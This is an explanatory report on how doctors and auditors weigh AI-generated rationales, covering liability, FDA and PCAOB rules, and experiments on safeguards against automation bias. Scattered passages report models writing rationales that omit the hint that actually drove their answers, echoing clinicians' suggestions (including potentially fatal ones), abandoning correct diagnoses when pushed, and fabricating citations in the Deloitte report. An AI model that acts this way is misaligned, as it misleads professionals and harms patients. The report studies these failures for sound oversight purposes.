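Neither of Bernstein's studies seems to have varied whether the AI system gave reasons, and a rationale could change the results in either direction. A note describing "a bright crescent along the left side of the skull" would show jurors exactly where the radiologist should have looked, so overriding it might seem worse than overriding a bare alert. If the radiologist had followed wrong advice, jurors might be more sympathetic if the rationale was convincing. But they would already know it was wrong when they read it, so its flaws might seem more obvious to them than they had to a busy doctor.

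Mock jurors also decide from a short case description, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate, and many claims settle before reaching a jury. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing versions of a case than for predicting verdicts.

### The bind for the doctor

The table applies the 2025 brain-bleed results to a radiologist who works with an AI system.

| | The AI advice was right | The AI advice was wrong |
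|---|---|---|
| Radiologist followed it | No missed bleed, so no claim over one | Patient won over 50% of participants |
| Radiologist overrode it | Patient won over nearly 75% | No missed bleed, so no claim over one |

The radiologist has to decide whether to follow or override the model without knowing whether it is right. Any claim arises because that decision turned out badly, and jurors know this when they judge it.

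The risk of being sued gives radiologists a reason to act on any suspicion, whether it is their own or the system's. Suppose the system flags 100 scans that a radiologist considers normal, and five of them really show a bleed. Acting on every flag would catch the five but put 95 people through unnecessary follow-up. A radiologist who thought only about lawsuits would order follow-up for all 100, because missing the five bleeds could lead to claims that are hard to defend, while the other 95 patients are unlikely to sue over an extra scan. When the system finds nothing but the radiologist is worried, accepting the system's result offers little protection, since half the participants still blamed the radiologist who had done so.

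Treatment decisions are harder to resolve this way because every option carries some risk. If a model recommends an unusual dose with a persuasive explanation, a doctor who follows it and harms the patient has departed from standard care. A doctor who refuses may later have to explain why the patient went without a better treatment, and, based on Tobia's results, sticking to standard care would not remove the blame.

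Better models would make overriding them riskier for doctors. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises a *JAMA* essay by Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues. The essay cites an analysis of 106 experiments, which found that adding a person to an AI system that already outperformed people made the results worse. It also cites research in which people, especially experts, rejected algorithms' advice even after learning that it was more accurate than their own judgement. If this carries over to clinics, more overrides will prove wrong, and patients' lawyers will have a record of the advice the doctor rejected.

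Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. Vinod Khosla, who co-wrote the essay, has invested in OpenAI. A model that is better on average can still be wrong about a particular patient. The law judges the decision about that patient, so a doctor who carelessly accepts the model's advice cannot defend doing so by citing its average accuracy alone.

### The American rule on independent review

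US law gives written reasons a formal role in deciding which medical software the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
2. It works from medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
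3. It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations.
4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, and not rely primarily on them.

Software that meets all four criteria is exempt from the FDA's device requirements, including review before sale. The FDA's non-binding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026) gives the current interpretation.

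Many of the tools in the medical experiments fail the first criterion. Software that makes a diagnosis from a CT scan or a photograph of a mole is a device, whatever reasons it gives. A product that read chest images, as GPT-4o did for Song's team, would be a device, while one that worked only from radiologists' written descriptions might not be. Software that advises patients instead of professionals is also a device, although the FDA does not enforce its requirements for every such product.

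According to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, the 2022 version of the guidance was stricter about software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA now does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A tool that works from text could therefore offer one diagnosis with an argument for it, much as GPT-4 did in the chain-of-thought group of the radiology trial, if other diagnoses were highly improbable.

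For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers explain the software's purpose, the information it needs, how it works, and how well it performed in testing. It also recommends that the software show the doctor the relevant facts about the patient and any missing or unexpected data with each recommendation. Software for urgent decisions does not meet the criterion, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA also says that automation bias increases under time pressure.

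Two of the FDA's examples fail only on this criterion. One suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using the written report and the patient's record. Its developer says it was trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, but doctors cannot see what information it takes from the record, whether the cases resemble their patients, or which variables most influenced its suggestions. The other ranks treatments for depression and shows doctors the patient information it uses, but it doesn't show them the full reports of the studies behind the ranking or which studies best match the patient.

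### Does a plausible rationale pass?

A language model may only appear to fix most of these failures. It can name the key variables, cite a study and explain how the patient matches it, but a rationale written to fit an answer may not describe the actual basis for the recommendation, which is what the statute refers to. The models that Afolabi and colleagues tested often left out the hint that had influenced their answers. If the hint were a suspected diagnosis in a referral letter, the doctor would be reviewing a list of symptoms when the variable that mattered most was the letter.

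A developer could reply that doctors do not need to know how a model reached its answer if they can verify the argument for it, since they accept advice from colleagues on similar terms. This is reasonable when the rationale points to material the doctor can check, such as a laboratory result or a guideline. It is much weaker when the rationale omits the evidence against the answer, because the doctor could then verify every statement and still be misled.

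Access to the material does not ensure an effective review. The physicians in the CORA study had the cited passages in front of them and still often changed a right answer to a wrong one. The FDA's criterion concerns what the software is meant to enable and does not set a share of errors that doctors must catch. Under the guidance, developers may need to test whether users can review the recommendations, but only "in some cases."

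A plausible rationale alone therefore does not serve the purpose of the rule. A rationale that comes with the patient's data, the full sources and a description of the software's limits might well satisfy the guidance, but doctors could still make mistakes by following it. The FDA would not have reviewed that software before sale, so the doctor's own check would matter more. The material used to qualify for the exemption would also help a patient's lawyer show that the doctor could have checked.

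### Do explanations make people feel less responsible?

Doctors might check less carefully if an explanation made them feel that the model shared responsibility for the decision. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tested this idea in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, using a task with much lower stakes. Their 200 online participants judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, saw an AI system's recommendation, and could then change their answer. Of these participants, 102 chosen at random also saw a chart of the features that had influenced the recommendation. The researchers had altered some of the system's inputs so that it was wrong half the time.

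In a questionnaire after the task, participants who found the system more transparent also held it more responsible for the outcome. Those who held it more responsible had more often given up a correct answer to follow the system's incorrect advice. The researchers conclude that transparency "shifts responsibility attribution toward the AI" and so encourages overreliance.

The evidence that explanations caused this shift is thin. Seeing the charts had a correlation of only 0.10 with holding the system responsible, which could easily be chance with 200 people. The stronger results link questionnaire answers to each other and to behaviour, and the researchers did not assign those answers at random. Someone who had followed the system all along might have decided afterwards that it was responsible. The path that the researchers propose also implies a small effect:

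**effect of explanations on perceived transparency (0.192) × effect of transparency on responsibility (0.664) = 0.13**

The study also used charts rather than written reasons, and nobody in it faced a patient or a lawsuit. Matschak and colleagues suggest repeating the test in health care and financial auditing, where a mistake would carry a real risk. Their result is still a useful warning that a doctor may feel a model has taken on part of the decision, even though, as the researchers point out, legal systems do not recognise AI as something that can bear responsibility.

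### Should developers or hospitals pay?

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, wants the law to move some liability away from doctors. Its framework of October 2026 divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the framework also targets indemnification clauses, in which one party to a contract agrees to cover another's losses. In November the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants developers to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limits. It wants hospitals, insurers or vendors to be responsible when they require doctors to use a product that causes harm.

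The AMA's best argument concerns a model that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, when the doctor has no way to verify the inputs. The doctor may be unable to detect this fault, which the developer or the hospital can fix for every patient. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Axios that "you can't just hold the end user responsible".

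Hospitals generally agree that developers and vendors should monitor how their systems perform, since the systems' inner workings make flaws hard to find. Hospitals may be less willing to accept the AMA's view that they should also be responsible for tools they impose. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, has asked the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI. It opposes monitoring after sale that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk. That position concerns regulation, not compensation, but it shows that developers would resist some of the duties others want them to have.

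The main argument against shielding doctors from liability is that it could weaken their incentive to check the model's output. The doctor can examine the patient and open the second heart tracing, which the developer cannot do. Patients could also lose out if the law protected the doctor while a licence agreement protected the developer, as in Alabama. The AMA's insurance requirement would help only if patients could also win a claim against the developer.

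Whom the shield protects depends largely on what using a product "as intended" means. Software that avoids FDA regulation under the fourth criterion is meant for doctors who review the basis of its recommendations. A doctor who accepted the rationale for the man with chest pain without opening his tracings would arguably not have used such software as intended, and so would fall outside the shield. One who opened the tracings and made a reasonable mistake would often already have a defence under ordinary negligence law. The shield would add the most protection for doctors whose hospital requires a tool and gives them no way to see the data behind its advice.

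## Auditors weighing explanations from AI systems

Auditors examine a company's accounts and give an opinion on whether they are fairly stated. An auditor who relies on a model can be misled much as a doctor can, but has to keep a fuller record of the reasons for each judgement. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the standards for audits of public companies and inspects the firms that do these audits.

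Under these standards, auditors need evidence that is sufficient (there is enough of it) and appropriate (it is relevant and reliable). A bank's confirmation of a balance is usually more reliable than the company's own record of it. Auditors must document their work well enough for an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit to understand what they did, found and concluded. More senior colleagues then review the work. Everyone involved must apply professional scepticism, which means keeping a questioning mind and assessing evidence critically, including evidence that supports management.

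A model's rationale adds no evidence of its own. Suppose a company records a $2 million sale in December, and a model accepts it, stating that the contract transferred the goods on 28 December. The contract is the evidence, and an auditor who does not open it has only the model's account of it, however long that account is. *The Age of Generative AI* (2024), from the Center for Audit Quality, a US industry body, says that the duty to obtain sufficient appropriate evidence also applies to information produced by AI.

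### Brief and detailed memos

Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, tested how explanations affect auditors' judgements. Their working paper, which does not seem to have appeared in a journal, draws on Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model. According to this psychological theory, people weigh an argument carefully when they have both the motivation and the opportunity. Otherwise they rely on simple cues, such as whether the source is an expert.

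The participants were 98 audit managers with about seven years' experience on average. They read about a fictional insurer that had set aside $560 million for claims. The audit firm's specialist put the figure at $588 million, mainly because the specialist expected more travel after the pandemic, and so more car accidents, than management did. The audit managers decided how much of the $28 million difference to propose adding to the insurer's figure.

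The researchers randomly varied whether the specialist was a group of human valuation experts or the firm's AI system, and whether the specialist's memo was brief or detailed. The brief memo outlined the method and assumptions, while the detailed memo added a section on the factors behind the travel forecast. Commerford and Holman predicted that managers with a brief memo would have little to evaluate and would fall back on a preference for human experts. They expected the type of specialist to matter less when the memo was detailed.

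| Average proposed adjustment | Brief memo | Detailed memo |
|---|---|---|
| Human specialists | $19.20 million | $15.74 million |
| AI system | $12.76 million | $16.66 million |

With brief memos, managers proposed $6.4 million less when the estimate came from the AI system. The gap was under $1 million when the memos were detailed, and could easily be due to chance. These averages fit the prediction well.

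The evidence that detail made the difference is weaker. The average adjustment was $3.9 million higher when the AI system's memo was detailed, but the published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about $2.1 million to a rise of $9.9 million. Commerford and Holman report "strong support" for their predictions from a combined test. That test weights the human specialists' brief memo +1, the AI system's brief memo −1 and both detailed memos 0. Its significant result therefore shows only that the two groups with brief memos differed. A more direct test of whether the effect of detail differed between the two sources gives a one-sided P value of 0.05, or about 0.09 two-sided.

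There is also little evidence that the detailed memo made managers think harder. They spent somewhat longer on the case, but they had more to read. They also used more words such as "how" and "what" when justifying their decisions, which the researchers treat as a sign of deeper thought, although the paper's example includes "they know what to expect", which is not a question. These words made up 1.25% of the text with detailed memos and 0.91% with brief ones, a difference of about a quarter of a word in a typical 82-word justification.

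The experiment also cannot show whether the detail improved anyone's judgement. The case has no right answer, so a larger adjustment means only more reliance on the specialist. Studies of the elaboration likelihood model often compare strong arguments with weak ones, because strong arguments should persuade people who are thinking carefully and weak ones should put them off. Commerford and Holman varied only the amount of detail. The managers may have weighed the additional factors, or the length of the list may have been a cue that the system was competent.

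The AI system in the case was a forecasting tool, not a language model, and the researchers wrote its memos. Only 18 of the 98 managers had any experience with AI systems, so auditors who now use them every day may discount the systems' estimates less. The effect of detail, if it is real, seems more likely to carry over to language models, since their rationales are also written explanations. But detail from a human team is some evidence that they did the work, because it takes effort to produce, whereas a language model can list six factors behind a forecast in seconds, whether or not any of them influenced the forecast.

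### Explaining how a tool works

In another experiment, Joseph Brazel, Justin Leiby and two colleagues tested explanations of how a tool had been built, rather than why it gave a particular answer. The tools were data analytic tests, which search a company's records for unusual patterns. The abstract published by NC State suggests that when auditors use a test someone else developed, as they often do, they may feel less ownership of it and so act less sceptically on its results.

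AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* describes an experiment in which a test identified a warning sign of fraud. Auditors who had inherited the test with little explanation followed up on the sign less effectively than those who had developed it. An account of how the test was developed narrowed this gap. Brazel recommends that firms write such accounts and share them with everyone who uses the test.

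In both experiments, however, the tool's output went against the company's position, so an auditor who trusted the tool was also being sceptical of management. This is no longer true when a model's output supports management's figure. For example, a company might want to spread a $10 million repair bill over ten years, and a model might produce a fluent argument that the work extended the building's life. An auditor who finds this convincing has stopped questioning both the model and the company. In the MIT Solve experiment, written reasons made evaluators less likely to override flawed recommendations, and the same could happen here.

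Some explanations describe a model's calculation more faithfully than a written argument does. Gies Business (2025), the University of Illinois business school, describes using Shapley values to explain fraud predictions. This method, taken from game theory, divides a score among the factors that produced it:

**fraud score = average score + sum of the factors' contributions**

In a hypothetical case, the average score is 20%. Unusual revenue growth adds 40 points, late accounting entries add 30 and steady cash flow subtracts 5, giving a score of 85%. The auditor knows to look at revenue first. But the calculation would be the same if the company had bought a competitor, so the auditor still has to find out why revenue grew.

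### When auditors discount good advice

Auditors can also make mistakes by giving too little weight to sound advice. *The Impact of AI-Generated Audit Evidence on Auditor-Client Negotiations* (Godewatta, Phang and colleagues, 2025) summarises an earlier experiment in which auditors proposed smaller adjustments when evidence against management's estimate came from an AI system instead of a human specialist. The paper's own experiment found that clients react to the source too. Financial executives planned to concede more to an AI-supported adjustment than to a human-supported one if its size was within the range they expected, but less if it was larger.

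Moone (2026), in *Study*, describes two experiments by Mark Peecher and colleagues on why auditors resist advice based partly on AI. Several major firms in the Netherlands helped recruit experienced auditors. Before working through an audit case, some participants wrote about their strongest professional skills and others about their weakest. In the second experiment, a third group wrote about their commute. The case included high-quality advice based partly on an AI system. Auditors who had written about a weakness discounted this advice more than those who had written about their strengths.

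The researchers think that firms' emphasis on AI skills makes some auditors feel inadequate, and that these auditors dismiss the advice to protect themselves. The writing exercise gave the auditors no information about whether the advice was right, so at least some of their reluctance had little to do with the evidence. The researchers write in an article for the Illinois CPA Society (2026) that they had expected doubts about algorithms and their opaque reasoning to matter more. If the researchers are right about inadequacy, a more detailed explanation would not remove all the reluctance that Commerford and Holman observed.

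It is less clear that firms should adopt the exercise. Moone does not mention a version of the case in which the advice was wrong. An auditor who feels more secure might accept bad advice more readily or be more willing to challenge it, and the experiments as described do not show which.

### Generative AI and fraud risks

At the start of an audit, the team lists ways the company could be committing fraud. *Auditors Once Feared AI Would Take Their Jobs* (Wyle, 2025) describes an experiment in which novice and experienced auditors did this with or without generative AI. Novices with AI identified more relevant risks than experienced auditors without it, and experienced auditors with AI did better still.

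Wyle, who runs the audit business at Thomson Reuters, which sells such tools, gives no figures and does not name the study. Counting relevant risks can also overstate the skill of people who copy a model's list. If a model suggests 15 risks and ten are relevant, a novice who pastes in the whole list outscores an experienced auditor who thinks of eight relevant risks. Still, missing a risk at this stage is usually worse than including an irrelevant one, which the team can discard later. Listing risks may therefore be a safer use of a model than deciding whether to accept management's estimate.

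A chatbot may also help auditors decide when to raise a problem. In the experiment reported in *You've Got a Chatbot Friend in Me*, auditors were more likely to raise an issue that needed follow-up when a generative AI chatbot was used, especially if they worked remotely. They were also less likely to raise one that did not affect the audit. This is better than a general increase in speaking up, which would have included more issues that did not matter to the audit.

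These experiments varied whether auditors had generative AI at all. *Artificial Intelligence for Fraud Risk Assessment in Auditing* (Sari and Noviyanti, 2025) did the same, studying whether ChatGPT could stop irrelevant details from weakening 66 auditors' assessments of fraud risk. No published experiment appears to have given auditors the same language-model answer with and without its reasons. *The Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in AI-Assisted Accounting Fraud Detection* (Gonzalez, Amo and Smith, 2026) sets out a design that varies both whether a fraud-detection system gives explanations and how accurate it is. The paper reports no results yet, and its planned measure is trust, which may not match what auditors do with a wrong answer.

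Using a model for one task could also affect how auditors perform later work without it. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters propose two experiments in which auditors either complete a task on loan losses themselves or prompt a model to do it. They predict that auditors who hand over the task will feel less motivated and then exercise poorer judgement on the next one. They also plan to test whether asking auditors to rank what they find rewarding about their work reduces the harm. No results appear to have been published.

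### Supervision and documentation

The PCAOB has no rule written specifically for AI, as the software company Fieldguide's *PCAOB AI audit standards* points out. CalCPA's *AI Standard Setting Regulation in Audit Part 1* likewise describes AI tools in audits as largely governed by older standards. Four of these matter most for a model's rationale:

- AS 1000 requires due professional care and scepticism.
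- AS 1105 covers the sufficiency, relevance and reliability of evidence.
- AS 1201 makes the partner in charge responsible for the audit and for supervising the team. Reviewers must evaluate whether the team did and documented the work, and whether the results support the conclusions.
- AS 1215 sets the test of whether an experienced outsider could understand the documentation. The record must also show who did the work, who reviewed it, and when.

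A model cannot take responsibility under these standards, so the auditor who uses its output must answer for it as their own work. A rationale can make it harder for a reviewer to judge whether that work was done. In the December sale example, the model might write, "Agreed delivery date to signed contract." This looks like a record of an audit procedure, but it is accurate only if somebody compared the date with the contract. A reviewer who doesn't ask who made the comparison may approve work that nobody performed.

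Accounting Today's *The AI revolution in accounting is real*, an opinion piece, makes a similar point about invented audit memos that look exactly like real ones, and also argues that autonomous AI cannot, by design, meet the standards on evidence and scepticism. This objection is fair if no auditor checks the work, but AI can also make checking easier. The University of Hamburg's *AI in auditing* describes a tool that links passages in a company's management report to the legal disclosure requirements they are meant to satisfy, so an auditor can go straight to the text. The study surveyed auditors at one German firm about the tool, which is weaker evidence than a test of how many errors they caught.

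Checking a rationale against a document is not enough if the document is false, because a model could accurately summarise a forged bank statement. AS 1105 therefore requires auditors to evaluate the reliability of information from outside sources that the company gives them electronically. The PCAOB has since published a policy statement describing when it will not treat a lack of separate testing as a violation.

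PCAOB leaders have mostly reaffirmed these duties without explaining how to meet them when using a model. At a meeting in November 2025, board members called for a "human-in-the-lead" approach and said scepticism and accountability were non-negotiable, according to King & Spalding's *PCAOB SEIAG Meeting Highlights* (2025). One of them, Christina Ho, argued in the PCAOB's *Leading with Clarity* (2025) for careful governance of accuracy, documentation and explainability, but against rules that would block useful tools. In a speech a week later, she said the board had fallen behind and that firms needed clear guidance on validating models and documenting their use, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025).

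George Botic, then acting chair of the PCAOB, warned in December 2025 that AI could "erode qualities that go to the core" of being an effective auditor, as quoted in NYSSCPA's *PCAOB's Botic Flags Opportunities and Risks in AI* (2025). In his spring 2026 PCAOB speech, *From One Acorn to a Thousand Forests*, he said that junior auditors learn judgement by doing basic procedures. If AI does these instead, new auditors may start their careers by reviewing its work, and Botic questioned how they will acquire the knowledge to do so. The fraud-risk experiment does not resolve this question, because novices who produce a better list with a model's help may still be unable to tell which items are wrong.

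The board's new chair, Jim Logothetis, is more optimistic. He thinks AI will strengthen accounting but can do only part of an auditor's job (Hood, *PCAOB's Logothetis*, 2026). Pressure for action has continued. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reports that AI was one of the two top issues in dozens of public comment letters.

A broader standard, QC 1000, is due to take effect on 15 December 2026 (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB shares Q&A on QC 1000*). It requires firms to identify and respond to risks to the quality of their audits, including risks from the technology they use. This requirement could cover failures that no single reviewer would notice, such as a tool that regularly misreads one type of lease.

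In October 2026 the American Institute of CPAs, the main US accountants' body, issued a practice aid on companies' use of AI in their accounts and auditors' use of it in their work. Bacudo (2026), in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*, reports the institute's warning that AI can distort evidence and judgements unless firms strengthen controls, supervision and scepticism.

### The Deloitte Australia report

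A well-documented failure of review at a large accounting firm occurred in consulting rather than auditing. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the department's system for penalising welfare recipients who miss their obligations. After the department published the report in 2025, Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist, including a book attributed to a colleague, and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

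A corrected version in October 2025 disclosed that the team had used a tool based on GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. As with the Alabama lawyers' motions, the conclusions may have been sound, but they could not have been based on the references.

The case shows that review inside a major firm, and then by its client, can miss errors that a specialist recognises at once. It does not show that audit procedures failed, because auditing standards did not govern the work. Rudge found the errors because the report was public, but audit files are confidential, so outsiders cannot check them. For public companies, a partner from outside the audit team must review the team's significant judgements before the firm issues its opinion. A PCAOB inspector might later examine the file,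 but in 2025 inspectors looked at parts of only about 880 audits.

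## Which workflow safeguards keep people checking

Several changes to how people work with a model might make reviews like the one at Deloitte more reliable. Researchers have run trials relevant to training, accuracy warnings, the order of work and access to evidence. The case for court certificates, second reviewers, sampling, planted errors and override logs rests mainly on argument.

### Training

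Ihsan Qazi and colleagues at Lahore University of Management Sciences tested 44 doctors in Pakistan for *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (*NEJM AI*, 2026). All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

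According to the trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, their final choice and sensible next steps. The group with sound recommendations averaged 84.9%, and the group with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

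The errors appeared in only half the cases. If the doctors did equally well on the other half, the errors lowered their scores by about 28 points in the cases where they appeared (14.0 ÷ 0.5). Every doctor had taken the training, so the trial shows that wrong advice can still lower scores after training. It can't show whether training reduced the harm, because there was no untrained group for comparison.

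The comparison group had good advice, so the 28-point difference includes the loss of useful help as well as any harm from being misled. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes another trial in Pakistan, in which trained doctors averaged 42.6% without a model and 71.4% with one. Taking 28 points from 84.9% leaves about 57%, so doctors who received a flawed recommendation may still have scored higher than they would have alone. This comparison is loose because the two trials had different participants and perhaps different cases, whereas a group without advice in the same trial would have settled the question.

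In a reply to Qazi's trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that wrong information misleads doctors whatever its source. The trial cannot test this claim, because no doctor saw the same errors attributed to a colleague or a textbook. If they are right, doctors need the habit of checking advice against the evidence more than lessons about language models. But a model can write a new rationale for each patient, so its mistakes may be harder to recognise than a textbook's.

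The paper on the other Pakistani trial concludes that its results underscore a "critical need for AI education", but the trial did not test education either, since both groups were trained. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave American doctors GPT-4 without special training and found a gain of only two points. The lack of training may not explain the small gain, because these doctors already scored about 74% without the model and had much less room to improve.

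Experience seems to reduce people's tendency to follow wrong AI suggestions, but not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing what they believed were an AI system's suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A 20-hour training course is unlikely to achieve more than years of practice, and it would take 10,000 working hours at a hospital with 500 doctors.

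### Accuracy warnings

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested warnings on 72 doctors with AI training in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. All the doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six vignettes, three of which contained planted errors. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was an average from three models of different families.

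Doctors with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it averaged about 15 points on each. This is the most direct evidence that a safeguard can help trained doctors deal with a model's errors, though the trial cannot separate the effects of the benchmark figure and the traffic light.

The traffic light may work less well on real errors than on planted ones. The researchers inserted the planted errors, so other models had a good chance of disagreeing with them. But models trained on similar material may share a model's own mistakes, and the light would then be green. A doctor who had learned to trust the light might check such a recommendation less carefully than one who had never seen a light. Running three more models costs little, but somebody would have to measure how often they miss the first model's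 own errors.

### Who answers first

People who answer before seeing a model's advice should find it easier to keep their own view, though the experiment on skin conditions gave only weak evidence for this. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared answering before and after seeing the advice, using 70 American doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the model's analysis before answering. The other answered with conventional resources, pasted their answers into the system, and then kept or revised them. In both groups, the system could also list where doctor and model agreed or disagreed and criticise each diagnosis.

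The doctors who answered first scored 75% before seeing the model's analysis and 82% afterwards. Those who saw the model's analysis first scored 85%, and the three-point difference could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the model-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

These scores are weak evidence of how well doctors catch errors. The researchers planted no mistakes, and the model alone averaged 87%, so doctors could have scored well by copying it. The model-first group may have made better decisions because they followed good advice more readily, and that would have hurt them if the advice had been bad.

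The group that answered first is more informative because its doctors recorded answers both before and after seeing the model's. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. They spent slightly longer on each case, 688 seconds compared with 631 in the model-first group, but this difference could also be due to chance.

Everett and colleagues credit their system's design for the overall improvement, because ordinary access to GPT-4 had barely helped doctors with the same cases in the trial by Goh and colleagues. The design may have helped, but the second-opinion group attempted every case twice, which could have raised their scores a little even without a model. The doctors in Everett's trial were also more used to AI than those in Goh's.

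Whether the doctor or the model goes first also affects the model's analysis. Everett and colleagues told the model to analyse each case independently, even when it had already been given the doctor's answer. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, and 3% of the time when the model had gone first. A doctor who went first might have taken this agreement as confirmation.

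*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) studied this echoing in 21 versions of eight models, using 61 published hospital cases. When the researchers added an expert's view that included the right diagnosis, the models listed that diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average. When the researchers added a misleading view that left it out, the models listed it 5.4 points less often. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed. GPT-4o also repeated 77.8% of the suggested next steps that expert raters had judged potentially fatal.

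Written reasons can persuade models as well as people. In a follow-up test, the researchers argued for a wrong but plausible diagnosis after a model had chosen the right one. GPT-5, with its extended reasoning switched off, gave up the right diagnosis 16.5% of the time when they merely asserted the wrong one and 45.7% of the time when they added reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it up more often without reasons (73.9%) than with them (42.9%). A doctor is unlikely to know whether giving reasons makes a particular model more or less likely to abandon a correct diagnosis.

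Telling the model "I am not confident in my reasoning" recovered most of the accuracy lost to misleading views in the three models tested, although GPT-5 still repeated many of the most dangerous suggestions. Running each case 20 times and keeping only the next steps that appeared in more than half the runs cut the repetition of potentially fatal suggestions from 32.1% to 5.3% across all the models. It also removed about a fifth of the helpful suggestions and required 20 times as much computing.

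A simpler arrangement is to have the model analyse the case before anyone gives it an opinion, and to hide its answer until the doctor has recorded their own. The dermatologists in the CORA study worked much this way. This keeps the two first answers from influencing each other, but adds a short delay and a little more typing. A colleague's suspicion in a referral letter may still influence the model, so somebody has to decide which parts of the file it should see.

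### Reading the evidence

A source can show a doctor whether a conclusion is justified, whereas a second opinion gives them another conclusion to weigh. Warren and colleagues found that participants read fewer documents when an explanation was on the screen. They also recorded how often participants used the model's correct and incorrect predictions. Some participants saw an explanation of the model's verdict, and others saw an explanation of its uncertainty.

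| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened every document | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Used a right prediction | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used a wrong prediction | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |

The differences in how the groups used the predictions could easily be due to chance, so people who read explanations judged the predictions about as well while reading less. This is reassuring, but the participants were lay people judging eight selected claims, and the researchers had edited the explanations for consistency. Everyone could open the documents, so the study does not show how much the evidence itself helped.

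The most useful lesson from the study by Warren's team may be about layout. The team put the documents in the same window as the claim, and 64% of participants across all groups opened both documents for every claim. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, most people never opened a link. The tasks also differed, but showing a source beside the statement it supports takes little effort and probably gets more people to read it.

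Opening a source is only the start of a check. A professional can take each claim in a rationale and do four things:

1. **Open the source** through a database or publisher, not from text the model supplies. This exposes invented cases and studies.
2. **Find the passage** that is meant to support the claim. This exposes invented quotations and wrong page references.
3. **Compare it with the whole claim**, including doses, dates, conditions and words such as "may". This exposes real sources that do not support the claim, as with *Robers*.
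4. **Look for contrary authority**, such as a later ruling, a newer guideline or an awkward fact in the file. Asking the model to argue against its own answer, which had promising but statistically weak results with students, may suggest what to search for.

No published trial appears to have tested these four steps as a sequence. Skipping the later ones can make a document look better without correcting it. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed invented quotation marks from a brief but left the false legal propositions in place.

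The main drawback of checking every claim is the time it takes. At ten minutes a claim, a rationale with 15 claims would take two and a half hours, and few doctors have that long. They can save time by starting with the claims that would change the decision if they were false. An auditor who is deciding when a sale took place should open the contract before checking the model's summary of the industry.

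### Court certificates

Some American courts require lawyers to certify that a person has done this kind of checking. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Certificate Regarding Judge-Specific Requirements* (2024) requires lawyers appearing before Judge Brantley Starr to certify either that AI will draft no part of a filing or that a person will check whatever it drafts. That person must check quotations, citations, paraphrases and legal analysis against printed law reports or traditional databases. Yeary (2026) lists similar orders from judges in New York, Pennsylvania and California.

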